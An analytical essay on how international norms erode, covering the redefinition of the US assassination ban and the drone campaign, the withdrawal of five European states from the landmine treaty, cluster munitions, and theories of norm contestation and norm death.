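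Banka and Quinn conclude that the ban was at its strongest between 1976 and 2001. Trenta (2021), in *Death by Reinterpretation*, argues instead that officials around Reagan's CIA director, William Casey, had nearly destroyed the ban long before 2001 by blurring the meaning of assassination. The Lebanon plan supports his argument, since the president signed it. His account is harder to reconcile with Clinton's cautious orders and with American criticism of Israel's targeted killings of Palestinian militants. The American ambassador, Martin Indyk, said on Israeli television in July 2001, "They are extrajudicial killings, and we do not support that." In a poll the next month, cited by Kutz (2014) in *How Norms Die*, 68 per cent of Americans disapproved of the Israeli policy.

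### From one strike to hundreds

A week before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA's director, George Tenet, said it would be "a terrible mistake" for the agency to operate armed drones. Soon after the attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the CIA to kill members of al-Qaeda anywhere in the world. The agency drew up a list of about two dozen people and could add names without asking him again.

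On 3 November 2002 an American drone strike in Yemen killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, a senior al-Qaeda member, and five other people. It was the first targeted strike outside a conventional battlefield. Yemen had agreed to claim responsibility, but Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defense secretary, praised the operation on CNN. After that embarrassment, almost a decade passed before another senior official discussed a targeted killing on the record. The State Department continued to criticise Israel's targeted killings and maintained that the American strike was different.

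The second strike came in the summer of 2004, in Pakistan. Banka and Quinn collect these counts, which outside researchers compiled mostly from press reports:

| Period | Strikes outside conventional battlefields |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 1 |
| 2003 | 0 |
| 2002–2007, total | 9 |
| 2008 | 36 |
| 2009, President Obama's first year | more than in Bush's eight years |
| 2010 | 128 |
| 2009 to January 2017, total | 563 |

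The counts come from different groups and include some *signature strikes*, in which the attackers targeted people for their behaviour without knowing who they were. The programme began with a list of named al-Qaeda leaders and later expanded to include these strikes.

Some of the restraint before 2001 had practical causes. In 1999 an unarmed CIA drone spotted bin Laden in Afghanistan, but the Pentagon needed five hours to prepare a missile strike and he got away. Doubts about whether the plan would work had also influenced Reagan. Armed drones removed most of these difficulties, along with the risk to American crews, so the norm accounted for somewhat less of the earlier restraint than the change after 2001 suggests.

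### New meanings for "assassination" and "imminent"

After the attacks, James Baker, a former secretary of state, called for repealing the ban, and a congressman found 14 co-sponsors for a proposal to lift part of it. Bush left the ban in place, but his lawyers worked around it. Congress had authorised force against those responsible for the attacks, so they treated the country as at war with al-Qaeda. Soldiers may kill members of enemy forces in a war, and a state may use force in self-defence against an imminent attack. The lawyers concluded that neither kind of killing was assassination.

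An "imminent" threat had usually meant an attack that was about to happen. Bush's National Security Strategy of 2002 called for adapting the idea to terrorists, who give little warning. Under Obama, the Justice Department went further in a paper that leaked in 2013, writing that the government did not need "clear evidence that a specific attack" on Americans would take place in the immediate future. On that reading, a senior al-Qaeda planner could count as an imminent threat for as long as he remained active.

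One anonymous official later called the self-defence exemption "a legal fabrication to save face". Robert Grenier, who had led the CIA's counterterrorism work, said that what the agency would have called assassination before 2001 was now self-defence. Formally, the dispute was over how the ban applied, because officials accepted the ban and argued that their strikes fell outside it. But the ban now allowed most of what CIA officers had once thought it prohibited. Few other governments accepted the reasoning, and Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said that none did "except for Afghanistan and maybe Israel".

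### The open secret

Banka and Quinn call the government's handling of the programme *quasi-secrecy*, a mixture of official silence and selective disclosure. They describe four stages:

1. The government secretly permits something it used to forbid.
2. Journalists report it, and officials refuse to confirm or deny the reports.
3. Officials leak flattering details while keeping the programme classified.
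4. Once the public is used to the practice, the government acknowledges it and defends it, but still withholds a good deal.

When Robert Gibbs became Obama's press secretary, colleagues told him not to acknowledge that the drone programme existed. A Washington Post columnist found that the White House would talk about it if the coverage stressed how precise the strikes were. In September 2011, someone at Harvard asked Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, whether the CIA had a drone programme. Brennan replied that if it did, he was sure it would be run with the utmost care, and the audience laughed. Two weeks later a CIA drone in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen. Brennan confirmed the strikes in April 2012, and Obama defended them in a speech in 2013.

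This arrangement left critics without agreed facts or officials who would debate them in public. By the time the government acknowledged the strikes, they had been going on for nearly ten years, and a casual observer could assume that someone had settled long ago whether they were right. In July 2016 the government published casualty figures well below outside estimates, and few people reacted.

Banka and Quinn don't claim that either president planned it this way. Yemen and Pakistan, for instance, had insisted on secrecy for their own reasons. It is also uncertain how much quasi-secrecy changed public opinion. Polls found 83 per cent support for Obama's policy in 2012 and 65 per cent in 2013, but Banka and Quinn cite no polls on American strikes from the early years, when support may have been just as high. Three newspapers published about 120 articles on the legal questions between July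 2011 and July 2012, more than four times as many as in the previous year, and most Americans still approved. Many probably approved because the strikes killed terrorists without risking American lives.

Secrecy had a clearer effect on Congress. In November 2013 the Senate intelligence committee voted 13 to 2 to make the CIA report how many people its strikes killed or injured. The director of national intelligence lobbied against the requirement, arguing that such a report could expose intelligence sources, and the full Senate removed it.

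### Professionals, panic and torture

Kutz, a legal philosopher, asks why rules that seemed secure in 2001 collapsed so fast. In his view, democracies are good at creating limits on state violence but bad at keeping them in a crisis. He argues that these limits survive best among professionals who are partly insulated from politics, such as military lawyers and trained interrogators, who see the limits as part of their honour and expect to act consistently over a career. Voters and elected leaders mostly lack that training, and after a frightening attack, leaders can appeal to public safety and override the professionals. Kutz calls the way of thinking that results the "utilitarianism of fear", in which officials consider every option and judge it by how many American lives it might save. They then treat a ban that used to keep an option out of the discussion as one consideration among others,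 and eventually as an obstacle for lawyers to remove.

His theory fits torture best. After September 2001 the CIA waterboarded prisoners, and Justice Department lawyers wrote memos to protect the interrogators from prosecution. Many military lawyers and professional interrogators objected, but civilian leaders overruled them.

The political scientist Ryder McKeown used this case in 2009 to describe "norm regress", in which a government quietly departs from a rule, fights over it in public and leaves it without legitimacy. Charli Carpenter, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, thought he relied too heavily on the American public's apathy and should have looked at how other countries reacted. But she took seriously his suggestion that openly claiming a right to break a rule harms it more than breaking it and denying it. If so, she wrote, activists who pressed Obama to explain his policy on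 killing terrorism suspects might be defeating their own purpose.

Kutz's account works less well for targeted killing, as *How Norms Die: A Response* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014) also suggests. Kutz found few signs of military resistance to the drone policy, which officials developed more calmly than the torture programme. The CIA's leaders had been among the main defenders of the assassination ban, but nobody had to overrule them. Tenet changed his mind about armed drones within days of the September 11 attacks. The agency's Counterterrorism Center grew from 300 employees to about 2,000. Some individuals still objected. Elliot Ackerman, a former CIA officer, wrote that he and his colleagues felt they were doing on a large scale something they had sworn not to do.

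US policies on interrogation and drone strikes diverged in January 2009. On 22 January, two days after taking office, Obama restricted interrogators to the methods in the Army Field Manual. The next day, the CIA carried out the first drone strike of his presidency, in Pakistan, and hit the wrong target.

The law probably helps explain why the United States gave up torture but not targeted killing. Torture was a crime under a federal statute and an international treaty, whereas the ban on assassination was an executive order that did not define the term. Public opinion does not explain the difference, since the share of Americans who said torture was never justified fell from 32 per cent in 2004 to 25 per cent in 2009. Ending torture may also have encouraged targeted killing. Obama had criticised Bush's detention and interrogation policies, and Hayden believed that this made killing suspects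 more attractive to the new administration.

### More countries and higher targets

Ken Watkin, formerly the Canadian forces' top lawyer, surveyed the spread of cross-border killing in *State Practice in Assassination* (Articles of War, 2024). Canada accused Indian agents of involvement in the 2023 killing of a Sikh activist near Vancouver, which India denied. American and German intelligence agencies reportedly stopped a Russian plot against the head of a German arms company. Watkin also lists killings or plots linked to Iran, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia, among others. He quotes a retired Ukrainian intelligence officer who thought that countries with drone programmes could hardly complain about Ukraine's methods. The American example gave other governments an excuse, though not necessarily the idea, since Russia and Israel were killing people abroad long before 2002.

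The targets also became more senior. In January 2020 an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful commanders, in Baghdad. The Trump administration first cited an imminent threat, then said he had American blood on his hands. Britain, France and Germany issued a joint statement that did not mention the killing. In 2024 Israel killed the Hezbollah commander Fuad Shukr in Beirut and, hours later, the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in Tehran. That September it killed Hassan Nasrallah, Hezbollah's leader. In June 2025 it killed several of Iran's top generals at the start of a twelve-day war.

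On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the attack that began another war. Trenta and Sophie Duroy, in Verfassungsblog's *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (2026), call this the first time either country had directly killed a sitting head of state. The two governments announced the killing openly and emphasized his record, without offering a credible legal case. Duroy and Trenta think this shift from legal to moral reasons is dangerous because it is much harder to disprove that somebody was bad enough to kill than to rebut a legal claim. The break with the past was less sudden than they imply, since the United States opened its 2003 invasion of Iraq with air strikes meant to kill Saddam Hussein.

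### Erosion, or friction between two norms?

Mathias Großklaus argued in 2017 that "erosion" was the wrong description of what had happened to the rule against assassination. He saw the rule as a mix of two larger bodies of norms, state sovereignty and liberal thought, which had long been in tension. Governments could appeal to either one to reshape the rule. Sovereignty protects foreign officials and forbids attacks on another state's territory. Killing without trial violates liberal principles, but those principles can also favour killing one guilty man over fighting a war that kills thousands of conscripts. Simon Frankel Pratt, in *Targeted Killing and Assassination* (2022), likewise concludes that the American and international prohibitions survived but their content changed.

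This explains much of the record up to 2020. The United States relaxed the rule for terrorists but still treated foreign leaders separately. Sovereignty also still mattered for some countries. In September 2025 Israel bombed Hamas leaders meeting in Qatar, an American partner. The strike failed to kill the senior leaders. Members of the UN Security Council condemned it, and Israel's prime minister apologised to Qatar within three weeks.

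But friction and erosion can happen together. If governments keep a rule's name but narrow what it forbids, they accept and obey less of it than before. Khamenei's killing also broke the part of the rule that sovereignty was supposed to protect. Margot Donzé objected in *Does International Law Prohibit the Assassination of State Leaders?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that no general treaty or custom specifically forbids killing a leader in his own country. Duroy and Trenta replied that they meant a norm rather than a specific legal rule, and a norm can weaken regardless of the law.

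More threats and killings followed the first killing, which alone would not show that the norm had eroded. In March Israel's defence minister threatened to kill Khamenei's successor. In June American forces killed the leader of the gang Tren de Aragua inside Venezuela. In *Key Questions on U.S. Killing Tren de Aragua Leader Inside Venezuela*, Bridgeman, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) asked whether the killing was murder. In July President Trump said that he might kill a third "level" of Iranian leaders and that he "may be gone too", as Nerozzi (2026) reported in *Trump contemplates assassinating more Iranian leaders, warns he 'may be gone too'*.

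The early modern jurist Hugo Grotius had defended limits on such killings partly because rulers who allowed them would endanger themselves. Kutz thought this argument had little force against al-Qaeda, which could seldom reach senior Americans, but it applies to a war with Iran. On 24 November 2026 NBC News reported that American officials were again discussing whether to kill Iranian leaders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US mulls high-profile assassinations in Iran*. Supporters thought the killings could help end the war, while opponents warned that Iran might retaliate against American officials. The report relied on two unnamed people, and other officials may have raised different objections. The only objection it described was the danger of retaliation, whereas CIA officers in 1998 had believed they were not allowed to carry out such a killing.

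## Treaty withdrawals over landmines and cluster munitions

In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they were leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. They gave their reasons and served out the notice period, as Lithuania had already done when it left the treaty on cluster munitions. American officials had kept their ban on assassination while changing what the word meant, but these five governments withdrew openly and broke no rule by leaving. Anti-personnel mines, which all five had given up, are lawful for them again.

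### What the two treaties forbid

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near. Members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer such mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. The treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines or mines that a soldier sets off by remote control.

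The Ottawa Convention does not allow reservations, which makes it stricter than many older rules. Many members of the Geneva Protocol, including Britain and France, had reserved the right to use gas if attacked with it. An Ottawa member must do without anti-personnel mines even if a country outside the treaty invades it and lays them.

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters bomblets over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and can kill people for years afterwards, much as mines do. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans using, making, stockpiling and transferring these weapons. Its members may still fight alongside allies who use them, but they must try to discourage their use.

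Governments negotiated the mine ban outside the usual United Nations talks, where every state had to agree and the heaviest users of mines would not. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, gave governments fourteen months to complete a treaty and asked them to return to Ottawa to sign it. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries did. The United States, Russia and China never joined. They also stayed out of the convention on cluster munitions, as did Ukraine, Israel, Iran, Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland.

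### How far use and trade fell

Ninety-four countries had destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines by 2026, and about 40 of the more than 50 countries that once made them had stopped. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which publishes the annual *Landmine Monitor*, recorded about 25 casualties a day from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013. In 2019 it confirmed new mine-laying by only one government's forces, Myanmar's. The United States had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and barely used them after the 1991 Gulf War.

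At least 15 countries once supplied more than 50 types of cluster munitions to at least 60 others, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaigners' annual report. Since the convention took effect in 2010, no member is known to have supplied any except for purposes the treaty allows, such as training. Members have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million bomblets, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use by a member.

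The clean record of the cluster munitions treaty's members is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments that expected to need the weapons mostly did not join. The conduct of non-members is a better test. Several countries outside the mine treaty behaved for years almost as if they had signed it. The cluster munitions treaty had less effect on non-members. Syria and Russia used the weapons heavily in the 2010s, and American survey respondents objected to them far less than to gas.

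### From American shells to European exits

In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send Ukraine cluster munitions, in the form of artillery shells filled with bomblets, because stocks of ordinary shells were running low. Russia and Ukraine were already using cluster munitions. Neither they nor the United States had joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so the transfer broke no treaty. Ukraine promised to record where it used the shells and not to fire them into cities. Britain, Canada and Spain restated their opposition to the weapon but did not condemn the United States.

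In November 2024 Biden also approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, to slow Russian infantry advancing on foot. The transfer reversed a 1992 American decision to stop exporting them. The mines run on batteries and become inert within about two weeks, but the Ottawa Convention makes no exception for such mines. Ukraine was a member, so it broke the treaty by accepting them.

In July 2024, Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and on 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave it. Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland announced the same intention in April. Latvia's parliament was the first to vote for withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty, in mid-April, according to Counter-IED Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move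 to exit landmine ban*.

The dates on which the five joined come from Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, and most of the dates of notice from Human Rights Watch (2025):

| Country | Joined the mine ban | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
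| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Abramson (2026) wrote in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members. In a release from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the campaign against cluster munitions, blamed Lithuania's earlier exit and warned of "a wider domino effect". The order of events fits her view, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that neighbours facing the same threat consulted each other and decided the same way. However, Russia's invasion had begun three years earlier, so the threat alone does not explain the timing. Lithuania's exit and the American transfers may well have made leaving easier to defend.

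Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member that is at war when its six months' notice runs out stays bound by the treaty until the war ends. So in July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. The treaty has no provision for this, and Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) calls the attempt unlawful but describes the other five states as withdrawing legally.

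### The case for leaving and the replies

Finland has a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia and a small peacetime army, and mines can delay an attacker while reserves arrive. Russia never joined the treaty and is free to use mines. Ukraine's foreign ministry has argued that Russia's mass use of them gave the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage". The withdrawing governments say they would use mines responsibly. Finland plans to keep its mines in warehouses and lay none in peacetime. All five withdrawing countries remain bound by an older, weaker agreement that requires armies to record minefields and take precautions for civilians.

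The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) rejects any return of anti-personnel mines, and on 30 November 2026 its vice-president called for condemnation of their use by anyone, in any circumstances (ICRC, 2026). Either a soldier or a farmer can set off a mine, and mines usually outlast the war. Croatia declared its minefields cleared only in 2026, thirty-one years after its war ended. Civilians made up 90 per cent of the people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in 2024, and nearly half of those civilians were children, according to the ICRC's *These weapons belong in the past* (2026).

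The Red Cross and the campaigners also object to the timing. Governments wrote these treaties for war, when the temptation to use the weapons is greatest. If members leave whenever a war seems likely, the treaties will bind only countries that have little need for mines.

Much of the disagreement is about how useful the mines are. A study that the Red Cross commissioned in the 1990s found that anti-personnel mines had rarely, if ever, made much difference to the outcome of the 26 conflicts it examined. Supporters of withdrawal can point to Ukraine's 2023 offensive, which stalled partly in deep Russian minefields. But those fields also contained many anti-vehicle mines, which treaty members may lay. Anti-personnel mines help mainly by stopping soldiers from creeping forward to remove the anti-vehicle mines by hand. Whether that benefit justifies the harm to civilians is hard to judge from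 the 2023 offensive, because both kinds of mine lay together and drones and artillery also covered the ground.

The promise of responsible use is partly credible, because a government that mines its own border mainly endangers its own citizens and so has good reason to keep maps. Maps are harder to keep during a retreat, or when artillery and aircraft scatter the mines. Norway also borders Russia, though for only about 200 kilometres, and it has stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said in 2025 that he regretted Finland's decision to leave because it would weaken the stigma on mines elsewhere.

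### Production, use and casualties in 2026

Finland destroyed more than a million mines after joining the treaty. In October 2026 its army said it planned to buy a million new ones for €100 million (Militarnyi, *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million*, 2026). Some will have tripwires and the rest will respond to pressure. The army hopes to sign contracts by the end of 2027, start production in Finland by 2028 and receive the full order in the 2030s. It also wants factories that can quickly increase output in a crisis. *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* (Overton, 2026) warns of civilian casualties and weaker humanitarian protections.

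Mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report on the latest *Landmine Monitor*, lists new mine use by the forces of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. None of the five countries that left the treaty is on the list. Half of the casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which had ever joined the treaty. Casualties in Syria rose by more than 50 per cent, largely because people were returning to homes on contaminated land. The global total is therefore almost no evidence yet of the withdrawals' effect.

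Casualties from cluster munitions are more closely connected with current fighting. These weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, nearly 240 per cent more than in the previous year, according to MAG (2026), a mine-clearance charity. Attacks caused 946 of those casualties, and leftover bomblets caused the other 117. At least 927 of the casualties were in Ukraine. Thailand used cluster munitions against Cambodia in 2025, and Iran fired them at Israel in 2026.

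Eighteen countries, none of them members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, still make these weapons or reserve the right to. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports evidence of new production in nine of them, including Poland, Romania and Israel. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, but the country has since resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its annual resolution supporting the convention with 138 votes, 25 of them from non-members. Only Russia and the United States voted against it, the United States for the first time.

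The convention's members held a review conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. Xinhua's *3rd cluster munitions review conference opens in Laos* (2026) notes that Laos is among the countries most heavily affected by cluster munitions. Bomblets still kill farmers and children there more than fifty years after American bombing stopped. Human Rights Watch had urged delegates to condemn production, transfers and use by countries outside the treaty. The convention has a new five-year action plan, which CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) praises for its attention to the environment.

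### What a lawful exit does to a norm

The five governments withdrew from the mine ban openly and kept their obligations until the notice period ended. In that way they showed the ban more respect than a secret violator would have, and they supported the principle that a state should honour a treaty for as long as it belongs to it.

The withdrawals do more damage to the specific rule against mines. When Russia denies dropping tear gas into trenches, it does not openly challenge the rule against doing so. Its neighbours said openly that the ban on mines should no longer bind them, so they are disputing the norm's validity. They argued that a country next to Russia needs mines, not that mines are harmless. But most governments that want mines have a dangerous neighbour, so many others could make the same argument. The treaty's drafters wrote "never under any circumstances" precisely to exclude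 it.

Because the exits were lawful, the treaty's remaining members could express regret but had no legal complaint. If Finland lays mines in a future war, they will also be unable to condemn it for breaking the treaty.

Ukraine's suspension of the treaty while under invasion met firmer legal resistance than the withdrawals of five countries at peace, which drew no formal objections. Switzerland's government decided in October 2025 to object to the suspension as incompatible with international law, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*. Canada and the United Nations also held that the treaty does not allow it. The objections have a logic, even if they seem harsh, because if one member could suspend the ban when attacked, every other member could do the same, and the treaty would apply only in peacetime.

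By December 2026 no country outside the region had left the mine ban. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined during the same period, and the treaty had 162 members. The norm has clearly eroded along Russia's western border, where governments have left the treaty and one of them is ordering mines, but its formal acceptance has held up elsewhere.

Companies from Bulgaria, which belongs to the cluster munitions convention, may soon help deliver the weapons to Ukraine. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye. According to Handicap International, Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies would handle the delivery.

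## Why some rules weakened and others held

Russia denies using tear gas in Ukraine, whereas Finland openly left the mine ban. Political scientists disagree about which does a norm more harm. Some blame unpunished violations, others blame open arguments that the norm should not be binding, and still others think norms usually survive both.

### Violations that nobody punishes

*Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) examines how governments come to abolish norms that used to be strong. In a 2012 paper, Panke and Petersohn had argued that erosion starts when someone breaks a norm and suffers no penalty. Others then copy the violation, until people stop calling it one. Tanisha Fazal and Seva Gunitsky describe a slow version of this in a blog post, *How Norms Die*, which shares its title with Kutz's article. They argue that small infractions at the edges of a norm add up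 if its main supporters let them pass. Their example is Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, which took only part of Ukraine and met a fairly mild response. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

Weak reactions to gas attacks seem to encourage the violator more than other states. Iraq in the 1980s and Russia in Ukraine both kept using gas after weak reactions, but hardly any other government copied them, perhaps because few armies have much use for it. By contrast, many governments have exiles or militants they would like dead, and killings abroad spread after the American drone campaign.

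Punishing violations does not guarantee that a rule will hold, either. The United States responded to Germany's 1917 submarine campaign by entering the war, about as severe a penalty as exists, yet German submarines were again sinking ships without warning in 1939. In the landmine case, there was no violation to punish. If neighbouring countries imitated Lithuania at all, they imitated its lawful exit from another treaty.

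### Precise rules and vague ones

Panke and Petersohn's 2016 paper, which draws on six case studies, adds several conditions. Challengers tend to break a norm if there is no standing forum for negotiation, and to negotiate if there is one. They have to be stronger than the norm's defenders to succeed. The result then depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its surroundings are. Governments abolish a precise norm when conditions are changing, because they cannot reinterpret it to suit the new conditions. A vague norm in a stable setting survives with a narrower scope.

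Lawyers can narrow a vague rule by reinterpreting it. The American ban on assassination did not define "assassination", so lawyers could argue that the ban didn't cover drone strikes. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines was too precise to narrow in this way, so Finland withdrew from it when Russia became more dangerous.

But the five departing governments were not stronger than the treaty's defenders, who outnumbered them by about thirty to one. They could not have abolished the ban for everybody, but they didn't need to, because the treaty let each member leave on its own. In this case, then, Panke and Petersohn are right about the effect of precision but wrong that challengers must be strong.

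It is also hard to say how precise some norms are. The nuclear norm is rather vague in law but very precise in practice, because nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for anything else. Legro stressed that the submarine rule broke down even though it was precise.

Wording seems to affect how a rule weakens more than whether it weakens. Governments can quietly narrow a vague rule in legal memos. To escape a precise one, they usually have to withdraw from it or break it, and if they break it, they may have to lie about it.

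### Disputes over application and over validity

*Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) argues that researchers worry too much about disputes as such. Nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every situation, so people will always argue about whether it covers a given case and what it requires there. These disputes over application can strengthen a norm, because everyone who takes part accepts that it binds, and the answer makes it clearer. In their view, a norm weakens when people dispute its validity, meaning whether it should bind at all, and those disputes become permanent. People can then no longer agree on what counts as a violation, so condemning one becomes difficult.

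Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's example of a harmless dispute is the *responsibility to protect*. In 2005 the members of the United Nations agreed that every state must protect its people from genocide, ethnic cleansing, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and that the Security Council should step in if a state failed badly. In 2008 the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked this duty when Myanmar's military rulers refused foreign help after a cyclone. Other governments disagreed, and the argument established that the norm does not normally cover natural disasters. The Council authorised force in Libya in 2011, but Russia and China blocked action over Syria. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann point out that hardly anyone in these disputes denied the responsibility itself, and that in 2009 most of the General Assembly refused to renegotiate it.

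This reading is generous, because the two researchers admit that governments have applied the norm inconsistently, and a principle everyone accepts does little to help people under attack if few act on it.

Whaling is their example of a dispute that shifted to whether the rule itself was valid. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, with exemptions for indigenous communities and scientific research. The United States threatened sanctions against countries that kept hunting, and by the end of the 1980s commercial whaling had stopped. The early arguments were about the exemptions, and Japan worked hard to present its hunts as lawful science.

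In the 1990s the whaling countries began to attack the ban itself. Its supporters had justified it as a temporary measure while scientists worked out how many whales were left. When some populations, such as minke whales, turned out not to be endangered, anti-whaling members still blocked or delayed any change. Norway and Iceland defended whaling as a sustainable use of nature. Several Caribbean and African governments with little interest in whaling joined them because they objected to Western environmentalists telling the rest of the world what to eat. In 2006 the pro-whaling side passed a resolution against the ban, but without the three-quarters majority needed to change the rules.

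Yet the catch stayed small. Norway and Iceland together took 516 minke whales in 2012, while demand for whale meat was falling. Acceptance of the norm had dropped well before compliance did. If erosion began with unpunished violations, compliance would have dropped first. American sanctions had helped to stop the hunting, but continued threats and activists' attacks on whaling ships helped weaken the norm by turning whaling into a matter of national principle. The International Whaling Commission also had no body that could settle disputes. In 2019 Japan left the commission, much as the five European governments would later leave the mine ban, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

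Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, tested the argument on six norms. Besides whaling and the responsibility to protect, they studied the ban on torture, the duty to prosecute atrocities, the slave trade, and privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy trade. Norms tended to weaken when challengers disputed whether their core claims were valid. They stayed robust when the dispute was about how to apply them and eventually ended. In the four modern cases, whether disputes turned to validity depended on whether governments thought international institutions treated them fairly. In the two historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered.

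That last finding reduces the disagreement with Panke and Petersohn, who emphasize power. Dal Mastio and Panizza contrast this emphasis with Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's view that institutions matter more, and both views could be right about different periods. The submarine and bombing rules resemble the older cases, since no institution in 1940 could hear a complaint and settle it.

### Fairness, torture and hidden challenges

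In the modern cases, the evidence that fairness matters comes largely from one comparison. *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) compares the International Criminal Court with the ban on torture. The court prosecutes atrocities when the states concerned cannot or will not. After its prosecutor sought the arrest of Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2008, the African Union asked the Security Council to suspend the case to protect peace efforts in Darfur. The Council took note of the request but did not suspend the case. It also refused to postpone a case against Kenyan leaders.

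African governments moved from criticising these cases to calling the court a colonial tool, and in 2016 the African Union urged its members to leave. By 2024 only Burundi had left, but many governments had stopped cooperating with it, and al-Bashir had travelled abroad more than 75 times since his indictment.

The United States challenged the torture ban from a much stronger position and failed. In 2006 its officials defended their interrogation methods before the UN's Committee against Torture, which reviews every member of the torture treaty by the same procedure. The committee rejected their arguments. The United States kept taking part in the reviews, very few governments copied it, and by 2008 the challenge had almost disappeared.

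Lesch and colleagues attribute this partly to the committee's equal treatment of states, and also to pressure from allies and doubts inside the American agencies. They present the two cases as an illustration that needs further testing, and the cases differ in other ways. African governments shared a colonial history that made the complaint easy to spread, while the United States was arguing only for itself. Fairness also doesn't explain much about landmines, because the departing governments complained about Russia, not about how the treaty's members had treated them.

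The torture case also shows how hard it can be to separate application from validity. Without rejecting the ban, lawyers in the Bush administration argued that pain amounted to torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death, and that the treaty did not fully apply to certain prisoners and places. Lesch and colleagues consider this an attack on validity disguised as a dispute over application, because the ban allows no exceptions, even in emergencies.

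They are probably right about torture, but researchers could use the same reasoning to explain away any case that contradicts the theory. If a norm weakens after a dispute over its application, a researcher can decide afterwards that the dispute was really about its validity. The redefinition of assassination could easily be reclassified in this way. To avoid this, researchers would need to classify each argument before they know the outcome, perhaps by checking whether the government making it accepts it from others. American officials defended their own targeted killings while criticising Israel's, which suggests that they wanted an exemption rather than a clearer rule.

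The political scientist Anette Stimmer (2025) draws a finer distinction, between agreement on the norm that justifies an act and agreement on the act itself. She uses the term *norm neglect* for cases where governments accept an act but disagree about the norm behind it. Drone strikes came close to this, since few governments accepted the American legal reasoning but most tolerated the strikes.

Two other cases fit the theory badly. Germany and Britain argued mostly about how the submarine rule applied to armed merchant ships, yet the rule still collapsed in wartime. Eisenhower and Dulles disputed the validity of the nuclear taboo in 1953, and it grew stronger. However, their dispute was private and the norm was still forming. Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* suggests that a challenge may also do little harm because even someone who rejects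 a norm confirms that it exists. Russia's use of tear gas is a different case, which a theory about arguments does little to explain because Russia denies the use instead of defending it.

### Do norms die?

In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue that norms belong to larger structures of rules and can survive even heavy non-compliance. They think much of this research makes the mistake of studying each norm in isolation and judging its strength by whether states comply. In their view, a norm vanishes only if the whole area of life it regulates vanishes too. What looks like death is usually *obsolescence* (the norm has lost its relevance), *replacement* (another norm has taken its place) or *modification* (its content has changed).

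Rules that fail can recover. Governments rebuilt the rules on gas and on bombing cities after both had failed in wartime. Even Kutz, in *How Norms Die*, allows that norms can be "latent, then resurrected", citing Obama's restoration of the torture ban. The lawyer Thomas Franck asked in 1970 who had killed the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, but *Norm Contestation in the Law Against War* (Lesch and Marxsen, 2023) still analyses disputes about that ban.

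The larger structure also softens a fall, as the older agreement on minefields does for the countries that left the mine ban.

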